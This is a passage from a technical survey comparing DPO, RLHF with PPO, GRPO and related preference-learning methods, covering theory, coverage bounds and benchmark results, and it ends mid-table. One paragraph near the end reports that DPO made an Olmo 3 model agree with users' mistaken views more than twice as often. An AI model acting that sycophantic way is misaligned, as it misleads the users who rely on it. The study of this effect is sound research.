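The advantage reverses if the reward network has the halfway restriction and the policy network doesn't. The reward model then gives all three answers the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged. DPO doesn't use the faulty reward model and finds the best policy. The table gives the values for these cases and for one in which both networks have the restriction.

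| Restricted network | True rewards of A, B and C | RLHF | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12, 12, 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Policy only | 12, 12, 0 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Reward model only | 12, 12, 0 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Both, in the same way | 24, 12, 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

In the last row, RLHF and offline DPO tie because they fit the same set of functions. Neither can rank the answers correctly, since any function in the set that puts A above C also puts C above B. Offline training gives the comparison between B and C as much weight as the others, which limits the probability of A. As online DPO makes A more common, it samples fewer comparisons between B and C, and almost all the rest favour A.

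This comparison is uneven, however, because online DPO receives new labels that reflect the true preferences, while RLHF's reward model is trained only on the reference policy's answers. A developer who could collect those labels could also use them to retrain the reward model.

If the reward and policy classes are both inadequate and one is larger than the other, either method can perform better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, A and B have a true reward of 1 and C has 0, with β = 0.1. The reward class contains a single function, which wrongly ranks C above B. RLHF reaches a value of 0.73 and DPO only 0.67, because the faulty reward still favours A. Another example shows that RLHF can do worse than DPO despite having the larger reward class, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005, which is too small to show that the reversal matters.

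Both kinds of restriction occur in practice. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, and developers with little computing power often train only part of a policy network.

### Tests on a small model

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using prompts from a safety dataset. An existing model that scores harmlessness stood in for true human preferences. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block of layers and its output layer. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its blocks.

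The results, averaged over three runs, followed the theory. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which the researchers attribute to an especially poor reward model.

The RLHF runs used a squared loss rather than PPO. This loss fits differences in implicit score to differences in reward, on pairs of answers from the current policy. To represent a strong reward model, the runs used the true scores directly, so they avoided the errors of a learned reward model.

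Another test compared the methods without restricting either network. RLHF gained an advantage as the researchers raised the reward multiplier from 0.4 to 1 and then to 4. In theory, online DPO with PILAF sampling takes nearly the same steps as RLHF while its errors in reward differences are small. The approximation gets worse for large rewards because the logistic function flattens. Doubling a reward difference from 4 to 8 raises the preference probability only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which hardly changes the labels.

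### What DPO has to learn from limited data

Even if the reward and policy classes are both adequate, one method may need more data. A reward model scores a complete answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so its first choice has to account for the tokens likely to follow.

Suppose that answers have two words and the reward depends only on the second, with 2 for a good word and 0 for a bad one. After the first word X, the reference policy continues with a good word 90% of the time, and after Y only 10%. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of X against Y by

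(0.9 · e² + 0.1) / (0.1 · e² + 0.9) = 4.1,

although the first word has no effect on the reward. A reward model only has to recognise good second words. DPO's policy also has to learn how the reference policy continues from each first word.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two-token answers. The first token has d numerical features, of which only k affect the reward. The policy's target can still depend on all d features, because they may all influence how the reference policy continues. With n comparisons, the mean squared error in reward differences is

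- at most of order k · log d / n for a reward estimator that uses only k features
- at least of order d / n for any way of fitting the DPO policy.

If d = 1,000 and k = 10, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

The reward estimator in this comparison has to search through sets of k features, which is impractical when d is large. A penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero is practical, but its guarantee is only of order √(k · log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only once n reaches about d². With a million comparisons in the example, the practical estimator's guarantee is about eight times worse than d/n, so the theorem proves an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

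Ordinary reward-model training uses neither technique. Plain maximum likelihood has the same d/n guarantee for a reward model as for DPO, so any practical advantage of the reward model depends on neural networks learning simple rewards even when training doesn't explicitly favour them.

Real rewards may also be more complex than the example. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and others in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With d = 1,000, these shares would reduce the 14-fold advantage to between 2-fold and 3.5-fold.

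A 2024 analysis by Nika and others instead favours DPO when there is a lot of data. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, the bound on statistical error is of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. DPO's bound is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is 100 comparisons per feature when β = 0.1. This analysis doesn't assume that only a few features matter, and it leaves the KL penalty out of the final score.

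Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either as a reward model or with DPO. When data was scarce, the reward model ranked new pairs more accurately than the DPO model. This supports the prediction that rewards take less data to learn, but it doesn't show that sparse features are the reason.

### Answers that nobody has compared

The examples with A, B and C assumed unlimited comparisons between all the answers, but a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can harm DPO. Its example has three answers and one comparison, in which the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂.

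| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Possible DPO result | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not, so a policy can minimise it while producing y₃ 90% of the time. RLHF's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so y₃, whose reference probability is zero, stays at zero. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that minimises it.

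The zero in the reference policy matters a great deal because a real language model gives every answer some probability. Suppose the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.001 and each of the others 0.4995. If the reward model scores y₁ and y₃ equally and y₂ far lower, RLHF with β = 0.1 gives y₃ only 0.2% of the time. But the data contains no comparison with y₃, so its score is a guess. If the reward model scores y₃ 0.84 above y₁, RLHF gives y₃ 90% of the time, as in the supposed DPO failure. A gap of 0.84 means a predicted 70% of people would prefer y₃ to y₁, which is not an extreme mistake.

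RLHF therefore moves towards y₃ only if it overestimates the reward for y₃, whereas the DPO loss doesn't depend on the probability of y₃ and so allows the bad policy. However, gradient descent from the reference policy above would never reach the bad policy if the policy stored a separate number, or logit, for each answer and converted these numbers into probabilities. Each gradient step on this pair would raise the logit of y₁, lower that of y₂ by the same amount and leave that of y₃ unchanged, so the probability of y₃ could only fall.

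A neural network lacks this protection because the same parameters affect the probabilities of many answers. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to choose among eight answers to each of eight prompts. For one answer missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

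### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that Xu and colleagues' example needs annotators who always prefer y₁, which no finite reward can produce. They construct a version in which DPO's scores for y₁ and y₂ are almost right. If both scores are too low by e, y₁ and y₂ together get exp(−e/β) of the total probability, and y₃ gets the rest. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives y₃ about 10%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%.

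The proof also sets the reference probability of y₃ to zero, which makes the policy's KL divergence infinite and its value minus infinity. With a real reference policy, the loss of value would be finite, but the same small errors would still move a lot of probability to y₃.

Song and colleagues use such examples to compare how well the reference policy has to cover the possible answers in DPO and RLHF. They bound DPO's shortfall from the optimal value by a multiple of C · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit scores on the reference policy's answers, and C is the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that any policy could have. RLHF has a similar bound, but its C is taken over only those policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference, where R is the largest absolute reward the reward model can give.

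RLHF's bound is never worse for the same error, but neither bound is useful for a real language model. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so DPO's C is at least that large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF's limit on KL divergence is 20. A policy can stay within that limit while assigning 10% probability to an answer that has probability e^(−200) under the reference, so RLHF's C can be enormous too.

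An experiment with HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, gives more practical evidence. DPO measures the distance from the reference policy only on answers in the dataset. HyPO keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own answers, which need no labels. The table reports GPT-4's judgements of summaries from the two Pythia models, and the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama 3 8B.

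| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL from reference | HyPO's KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 45 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.4% | 30.7% | – | – |

The extra penalty kept the policy closer to the reference and improved the answers, as the theory predicts. HyPO still scored below published PPO results on the summaries, so controlling the KL divergence does not explain all of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also help by generalising better.

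Moving probability to unseen answers can be useful. Suppose a single feature describes three answers, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the data shows only that the second is better than the first. A policy that extends the pattern will favour the third. Its probabilities might move from one third each to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred answer in the data is then less likely than before, but the policy has improved if the pattern holds.

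Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features. The training pairs came from 50 of the answers and excluded the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best answer more likely and the preferred answers in the training pairs less likely. A fall in the probability of preferred answers therefore does not by itself show that DPO has failed.

In another simulation, 500 answers shared no features and half were missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing answers, even though the data contained no information about their quality. Plain gradient descent with a separate logit for each answer can't do this from a uniform starting policy, so the starting policy, the parametrisation or the optimiser must have contributed.

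### Judging answers may be easier than writing them

A reward model can't add information about human preferences to the data it was trained on. But Swamy and colleagues found that using such a model to label new answers improved a policy, even when the reward model and DPO had learned from the same comparisons.

One experiment compared online and offline DPO on Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used the DPO loss, so the optimiser could not explain any difference between them. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With the same number of training steps, online DPO beat offline DPO according to GPT-4o. The gap was about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data.

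Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the benefit. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come from the number of extra samples. The benefit remained when they trained the reward model only on answers from the fine-tuned starting model, so a wide range of human comparisons was not essential.

Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as implicit reward models, and were better at picking the best of many new answers. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked answers about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

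The researchers propose that RLHF works better because of this difference, which they call a generation–verification gap. Networks tend to learn simple functions from limited data. If the true reward is simple, the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas offline DPO has to search all policies. Shi and colleagues' two-token theorem is a formal example of the same idea.

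This explanation predicts that online training will stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** The policy has little to plan, so writing a summary should be about as easy as judging it. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one point.
- **Overlap with a hidden summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. Judging well requires knowing that text, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

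Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a dataset covers them better, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for them. In the other test, the reward model has no access to the hidden summary of a new post, so it may have failed to help because it was inaccurate. A better test would vary how hard the answers are to write while keeping their length and the reward model's accuracy the same.

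If this explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough preference data, because the comparisons would then determine the best policy directly. The summarisation experiments showed no sign of this at the dataset sizes available.

### What carries over to rankings

The basic equivalence extends to ranked lists, because Swamy and colleagues' argument requires only that both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions, and that the loss depends on differences between scores for the same prompt. The Plackett–Luce loss meets this second condition, as do the group losses built from score differences. LiPO's simplest loss doesn't meet it, because it fits each score to its label separately.

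The results for cases where only the reward class or only the policy class is inadequate also hold for full rankings, if people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model. Given unlimited data, RLHF with an adequate reward class recovers the true reward and finds the best available policy, while DPO with an adequate policy class finds the optimal policy.

The example with A, B and C also applies to rankings. A and B are equally good, so swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. The loss is also convex in the difference between their scores, so it is lowest when that difference is zero. A DPO policy with the halfway restriction therefore gives all three answers equally often, as it does with pairs. Using a longer list can't correct for a policy network that is unable to represent the right answer.

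Shi and colleagues state their finite-data theorem only for pairs. A ranking contains more comparisons than a pair, but they overlap, so we can't extend the d/n bound to rankings just by counting comparisons. Longer lists can improve coverage if the extra answers differ from each other, though even 16 answers are a tiny share of those possible.

### What carries over to self-play

Shi and colleagues' results for online DPO apply most directly to iterated DPO with a fixed reference policy and accurate new labels. Their analysis does not cover resetting the reference every round, which changes the objective.

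Swamy and colleagues prove a different equivalence for SPIN, which treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own answers. If SPIN used a linear loss instead of a logistic one and always sampled answers from the current policy, its average update would be identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The update raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers that of a sampled answer, but the second part averages to zero because the average gradient of log π(y|x) over a policy's own samples is zero.

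Ordinary SPIN meets this condition only at the start of each round, when every pair has a weight of 1/2 and the model's answers come from the policy being trained. The first step of each round therefore has the same average direction as supervised fine-tuning. Later steps can differ because the weights change and the sampled answers no longer come from the current policy.

Nash methods need a separate theory because the equivalence and misspecification results assume a true reward, and no reward function can represent a preference cycle. Within a single round, the ideal update of SPPO, DNO or INPO solves an RLHF problem, with the win rate against the current policy as the reward. But a small error in one round changes the opponent in the next, so a result about one round doesn't show which method ends up closer to the Nash policy. Song and colleagues exclude intransitive preferences from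 their coverage theorems and leave methods that collect new preference labels to future work.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO with new labels collected during training. With a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is large if the reference policy covers good answers poorly. An on-policy learner can use a first batch of about C comparisons to find a better policy to sample from, which makes the next batch more informative. The paper argues that related methods, including SPO and DNO, already benefit in this way without special exploration. However, the first batch may be impractically large if good answers are extremely rare, and under the worst-case bound for INPO described earlier, self-play can then need exponentially many samples.

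## Head-to-head experiments between direct methods and reinforcement learning

In theory, either approach can perform better, depending on what the networks can represent, how much data there is and which answers the data covers. Experiments that train the same model both ways measure the difference in practice, although many also change the data or the tuning.

### Early comparisons with PPO

In the 2023 DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summarising Reddit posts. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's.

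By contrast, a tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and programming problems in 2024 experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues, whose three-answer counterexample showed how DPO can favour unseen answers. They first improved PPO by normalising the advantages, using large batches and slowly moving the reference policy towards the trained one.

The data may matter more than the algorithm. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, cites a 2024 study by Ivison and others that tested the effect of each separately. PPO scored up to 2.5 points higher than DPO in maths and up to 1.2 points higher in general tests, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

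### GRPO and the group-relative advantage

PPO is expensive because its value function is often a second model about as large as the policy. As *SALT* (2026) explains, this model also has to learn to value individual tokens from a reward that usually arrives only at the end of an answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and others introduced in 2024, does without a value function. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

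A_i = ( r_i − mean reward of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards ).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, usually with PPO's clipping and a KL penalty.

If a program checks four answers to a maths problem and finds one right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

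### How GRPO resembles a list loss

The Plackett–Luce loss for ranked lists produces the same numbers. If an annotator names only the best of four answers, only the first stage of this loss applies, which is the softmax loss with one preferred answer. At the start of training, it pushes the best answer up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25, as in the earlier ranking of four answers. The next table shows the pushes later in training, when the implicit scores are 2 for the right answer and 1, 0 and −1 for the wrong ones.

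| Answer | Softmax loss at the start | Softmax loss later | Dr. GRPO at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, later score 2 | +0.75 | +0.36 | +0.75 |
| Wrong, later score 1 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, later score 0 | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, later score −1 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

The gradient of the softmax loss shrinks as the scores separate, and most of its downward push shifts to the wrong answer with the highest score. The GRPO advantages don't depend on the scores. If the policy writes four new answers and one is right, the advantages are the same as before, however far training has moved the policy. They shrink only when the policy gets more answers right, and they are zero when all four are right.

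Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are right, the GRPO update for that prompt, before clipping and the KL penalty, is

( √(k(G − k)) / G ) · ( ḡ_right − ḡ_wrong ),

where ḡ_right and ḡ_wrong are the average gradients of log π(y|x) over the right and wrong answers. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. The losses for preferred and rejected sets also start in the direction ḡ_right − ḡ_wrong, because every score is then equal.

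However, the methods weight prompts differently. DPO on one random right–wrong pair at first gives the same weight to every prompt whose group contains at least one answer of each kind. GRPO gives more weight to prompts on which the policy's answers split evenly, and leaving out the division increases this difference. The table compares prompts with eight answers each, giving the even split a weight of 1.

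| Right answers out of eight | DPO, one random pair | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case in the last row can waste a lot of computation. Bay and Yearick estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. Larger groups reduce the waste. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards the all-correct and all-incorrect groups and samples more prompts.

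### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Because of this resemblance, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO works by contrasting good answers with bad ones, and that a larger group only makes the estimate of this contrast more accurate. In their tests, GRPO with two answers per prompt kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with 16, using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. If the 98.1% compares final scores, it includes what the model could already do before training, so two answers would preserve a smaller share of the improvement.

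When GRPO compares two answers with different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that only the order of the two rewards then matters, as it does for a preference label. For larger groups with right-or-wrong rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective as a sum over all pairs of right and wrong answers. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, the gradients of GRPO and DPO are both positively weighted averages of the same differences, g_right − g_wrong.

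This claim is weaker than saying the two algorithms are the same. The weights can differ from pair to pair and change during training, as the first table above shows. DPO also measures distance from the reference policy inside its loss, whereas GRPO uses a separate KL penalty or none. The proof assumes that both methods train on the same answers, but in practice DPO often trains on old ones.

### Fresh answers or a different loss

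In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the age of the training answers matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and, at least in their chat experiments, varied only how often they refreshed the model that writes the answers. One copy of the model writes answers while another learns from them, and the writing copy receives the learning copy's latest weights every s updates, where s is the synchronisation interval. With s = 1, training is fully online. With s = 100, the model writing the answers may be up to 99 updates old. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers.

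In the maths experiments, a program checked the final results. DPO trained on one random right answer and one random wrong answer to each problem, while GRPO trained on the whole group of answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
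| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scored 5.0 points higher on Math500 than offline DPO, but only 0.6 points higher than GRPO. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the test can't distinguish between the four methods that use newer answers. These errors cover only the randomness of sampling solutions from a finished model, not differences between training runs.

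The chat experiments used prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as training data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores from two judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
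|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Generating new answers at every update raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by 29.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 21.8 points with GPT-4o. Online DPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller, at 7.9 and 5.1 points. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but GRPO led by 3.9 points with GPT-4o. One loss may therefore be better than the other, but it is unclear which, and each method was run with only one choice of settings.

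The chat experiments also give clearer evidence that training on fresh answers helps, because every method kept its original reference policy. In the maths experiments, offline DPO kept its reference policy fixed, while online and semi-online DPO updated theirs along with the copy of the model that generates answers. Some of their advantage in maths may therefore come from being freer to move away from the starting model.

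Changing the loss in other ways made little difference in maths. Averaging DPO over all right–wrong pairs did no better than using one random pair, although Leng and colleagues found a small benefit from using groups of answers in their online experiments. Adding GRPO's loss to DPO didn't help, and neither did adding a likelihood term on the preferred answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' explanation, the likelihood term didn't help because those answers had not become much less likely.

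A model can score well on chat while getting worse at other tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together instead raised it to 57.3%, with chat scores at least as good as those from chat training alone. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer during chat training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for this only by choosing the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward.

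### Twenty losses and four model sizes

Li's OXRL study of March 2026 compared more losses, using the same code, data and optimiser for each. The models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, all trained on school maths problems from GSM8K. The direct methods learned from a fixed set of answer pairs that the models had generated themselves. KTO is a DPO variant that needs only single answers marked good or bad. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved, and the lenient score also accepts correct answers in the wrong format.

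| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points. Li takes this as partial evidence against the equivalence that Wu, Ma and colleagues proposed, but GRPO sampled new answers throughout training and DPO did not. The comparison includes no online DPO run, so it can't separate the effect of new answers from that of the loss. Given Lanchantin and colleagues' results, new answers look like the more probable cause.

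The order reversed at 7B. SimPO rose from last to first, and supervised fine-tuning fell from first among the offline methods to last. Much of SimPO's rise came from formatting. With lenient scoring, DPO was first and SimPO fourth of five, while supervised fine-tuning was still last. The 3B results, which are not in the table, depended even more on format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under lenient. One DPO run raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the lenient score to 42.9%.

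The gaps also nearly disappeared on other tests. Five methods that had differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by at most 0.5 points on MATH, which has harder problems that the 1.5B models had not trained on. GRPO solved 26.6% of these problems and DPO solved 26.5%.

Li then trained the 1.5B model with 20 DPO-style losses, five times each. None of the 19 alternatives significantly beat plain DPO after a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the p-value threshold to 0.0026 to account for the number of comparisons. ORPO, the best alternative, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, and its p-value of 0.013 would have been significant in a single test. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points.

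The result doesn't prove that the losses are equally good. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With five runs each, another loss with the same variability would need a true lead of roughly seven or eight points over DPO to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. The runs may not have been fully independent, because a bug in the software's data shuffling gave repeated runs the data in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, training ended at exactly the same value in all five runs. Li also used each method's published default settings, which may suit some losses better than others on this task.

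The choice of loss can still make a large difference when a method fails. At 1.5B, the standard version of GRPO scored 58.0%, while two other versions scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both measured after the first of three passes through the data. Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes the score by about one point therefore applies only to losses that work reasonably well.

The study covers one model family and trains on one task. It has no reinforcement-learning run above 1.5B, so it can't show whether GRPO would keep its lead at 7B. It also provides little evidence about self-play. SPPO, one of the 20 losses, averaged 52.6%, but it trained on the same fixed pairs as the others, without the rounds of new answers it was designed for.

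### List and self-play methods against GRPO

The broadest direct test of list methods is in the GraphDPO study, where GRPO scored below all the list losses on GSM8K but not on every other test. Liu and colleagues also ran two methods from outside that comparison, SPIN and SWEPO. SWEPO is a loss for weighted groups of answers.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
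| SPIN | 88.1 | 79.8 | 65.2 |
| SWEPO | 91.3 | 85.0 | 67.4 |

Neither method beats GRPO consistently. The SPIN result may not apply to the original method, because Liu and colleagues describe SPIN as ranking the model's own answers, whereas the original always treats a demonstration as the preferred answer.

The improvements on the two maths tests may also have a cause other than better reasoning. The starting model thinks at length before answering, and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens for GSM8K and 2,000 for MATH. It solved only 32.8% of MATH-500 before training. If the same limits applied during testing, part of every method's improvement could come from learning to finish within them.

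de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, tested a simpler way of using rankings. Their method stores past attempts, draws small batches from the store, and trains the policy to imitate the best one or few in each batch. It doesn't need several attempts at the same prompt. On questions that require a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got 35.5% right, compared with published results of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban it matched both methods when it kept the best one or two of five attempts. When it kept three, training collapsed, because batches with fewer than three successes also taught the policy to imitate failures.

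None of these studies trains SPPO, DNO or INPO in rounds, as intended, and compares them with PPO or GRPO on the same prompts and rewards. These methods' high AlpacaEval scores therefore don't show that they can replace reinforcement learning.

### Noisy rewards and rare answers

GRPO uses the size of each reward, while DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher. This matters when rewards are noisy. Suppose one answer always earns 10, and another earns 0 on average with a standard deviation of 20. The second answer scores higher in 31% of comparisons, so DPO's labels make the two answers look fairly close. With more noise, the labels approach an even split. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, its advantages average out to the true difference in reward.

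The advantage reversed in small simulations by de Vries and colleagues where rewards occasionally took extreme values. GRPO became unstable, while DPO stayed stable because it counts an extreme reward as just one win. With right-or-wrong rewards, neither problem is likely to matter much.

Another possible advantage of offline DPO is that its pairs can include answers the policy would almost never write. If the policy gives the right answer once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains it only about 8% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from the other groups.

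Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, gave models a passage that contradicted a fact the models had memorised, and measured how often they followed the passage instead of memory. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 55.8% of the time. Five versions of GRPO raised this to between 56.3% and 59.5%, while DPO on prepared pairs raised it to 64.6%. On test questions like those in its training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

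The experiment compares whole training recipes rather than algorithms alone. Four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions with no conflicting passages, and their rewards did not directly target following the passage. The fifth was rewarded for following the passage but still reached only 56.6%. GRPO's weak results may not be due to the passage's answer appearing too rarely during training, because when Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned the model to give that answer more often, GRPO added just 0.1 points. GRPO did raise the score on the ordinary questions, which it was rewarded for, from 0.44 to 0.56, while DPO left it unchanged.

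### What open training recipes use

Some developers use both methods. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, which are useful evidence because the institute has published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages after the initial training on text: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. They extended the last stage to open-ended chat, where no program can check the answers.

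The DPO stage uses a fixed set of pairs. Most come from delta learning, which pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and assumes the stronger model's answer is better. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the amounts of data for the 7-billion-parameter models. The version that reasons before answering trained on about 200,000 pairs and then on about 105,000 prompts with a form of GRPO that has no KL penalty. The version that answers directly used about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), these include 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 chosen with the help of GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

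Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage. They say DPO improves reasoning beyond what fine-tuning achieves and prepares the model for reinforcement learning. For the direct-answer models, they also chose preference pairs that encourage short answers, and the models stayed concise through the last stage. Offline DPO needs less compute and has a more limited role here than in the experiments where it competes with GRPO. It teaches the policy preferences drawn from other models' answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on its own answers. Further reinforcement learning produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

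RLVR doesn't necessarily repair problems introduced by DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and that the higher rate persisted after RLVR. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone caused more of this agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Tülu 3, an earlier set of open models, was trained in the same three stages.

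A developer can also skip the first two stages. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, mainly so that researchers could study how the original training data affects the result.

### Compute and engineering

Sampling new answers accounts for most of the extra complexity. The table compares what each method needs when a reward model provides the labels. If a program can check the answers, no reward model is needed.

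| Method | Models besides the policy | New answers during training | Answers used in each update |
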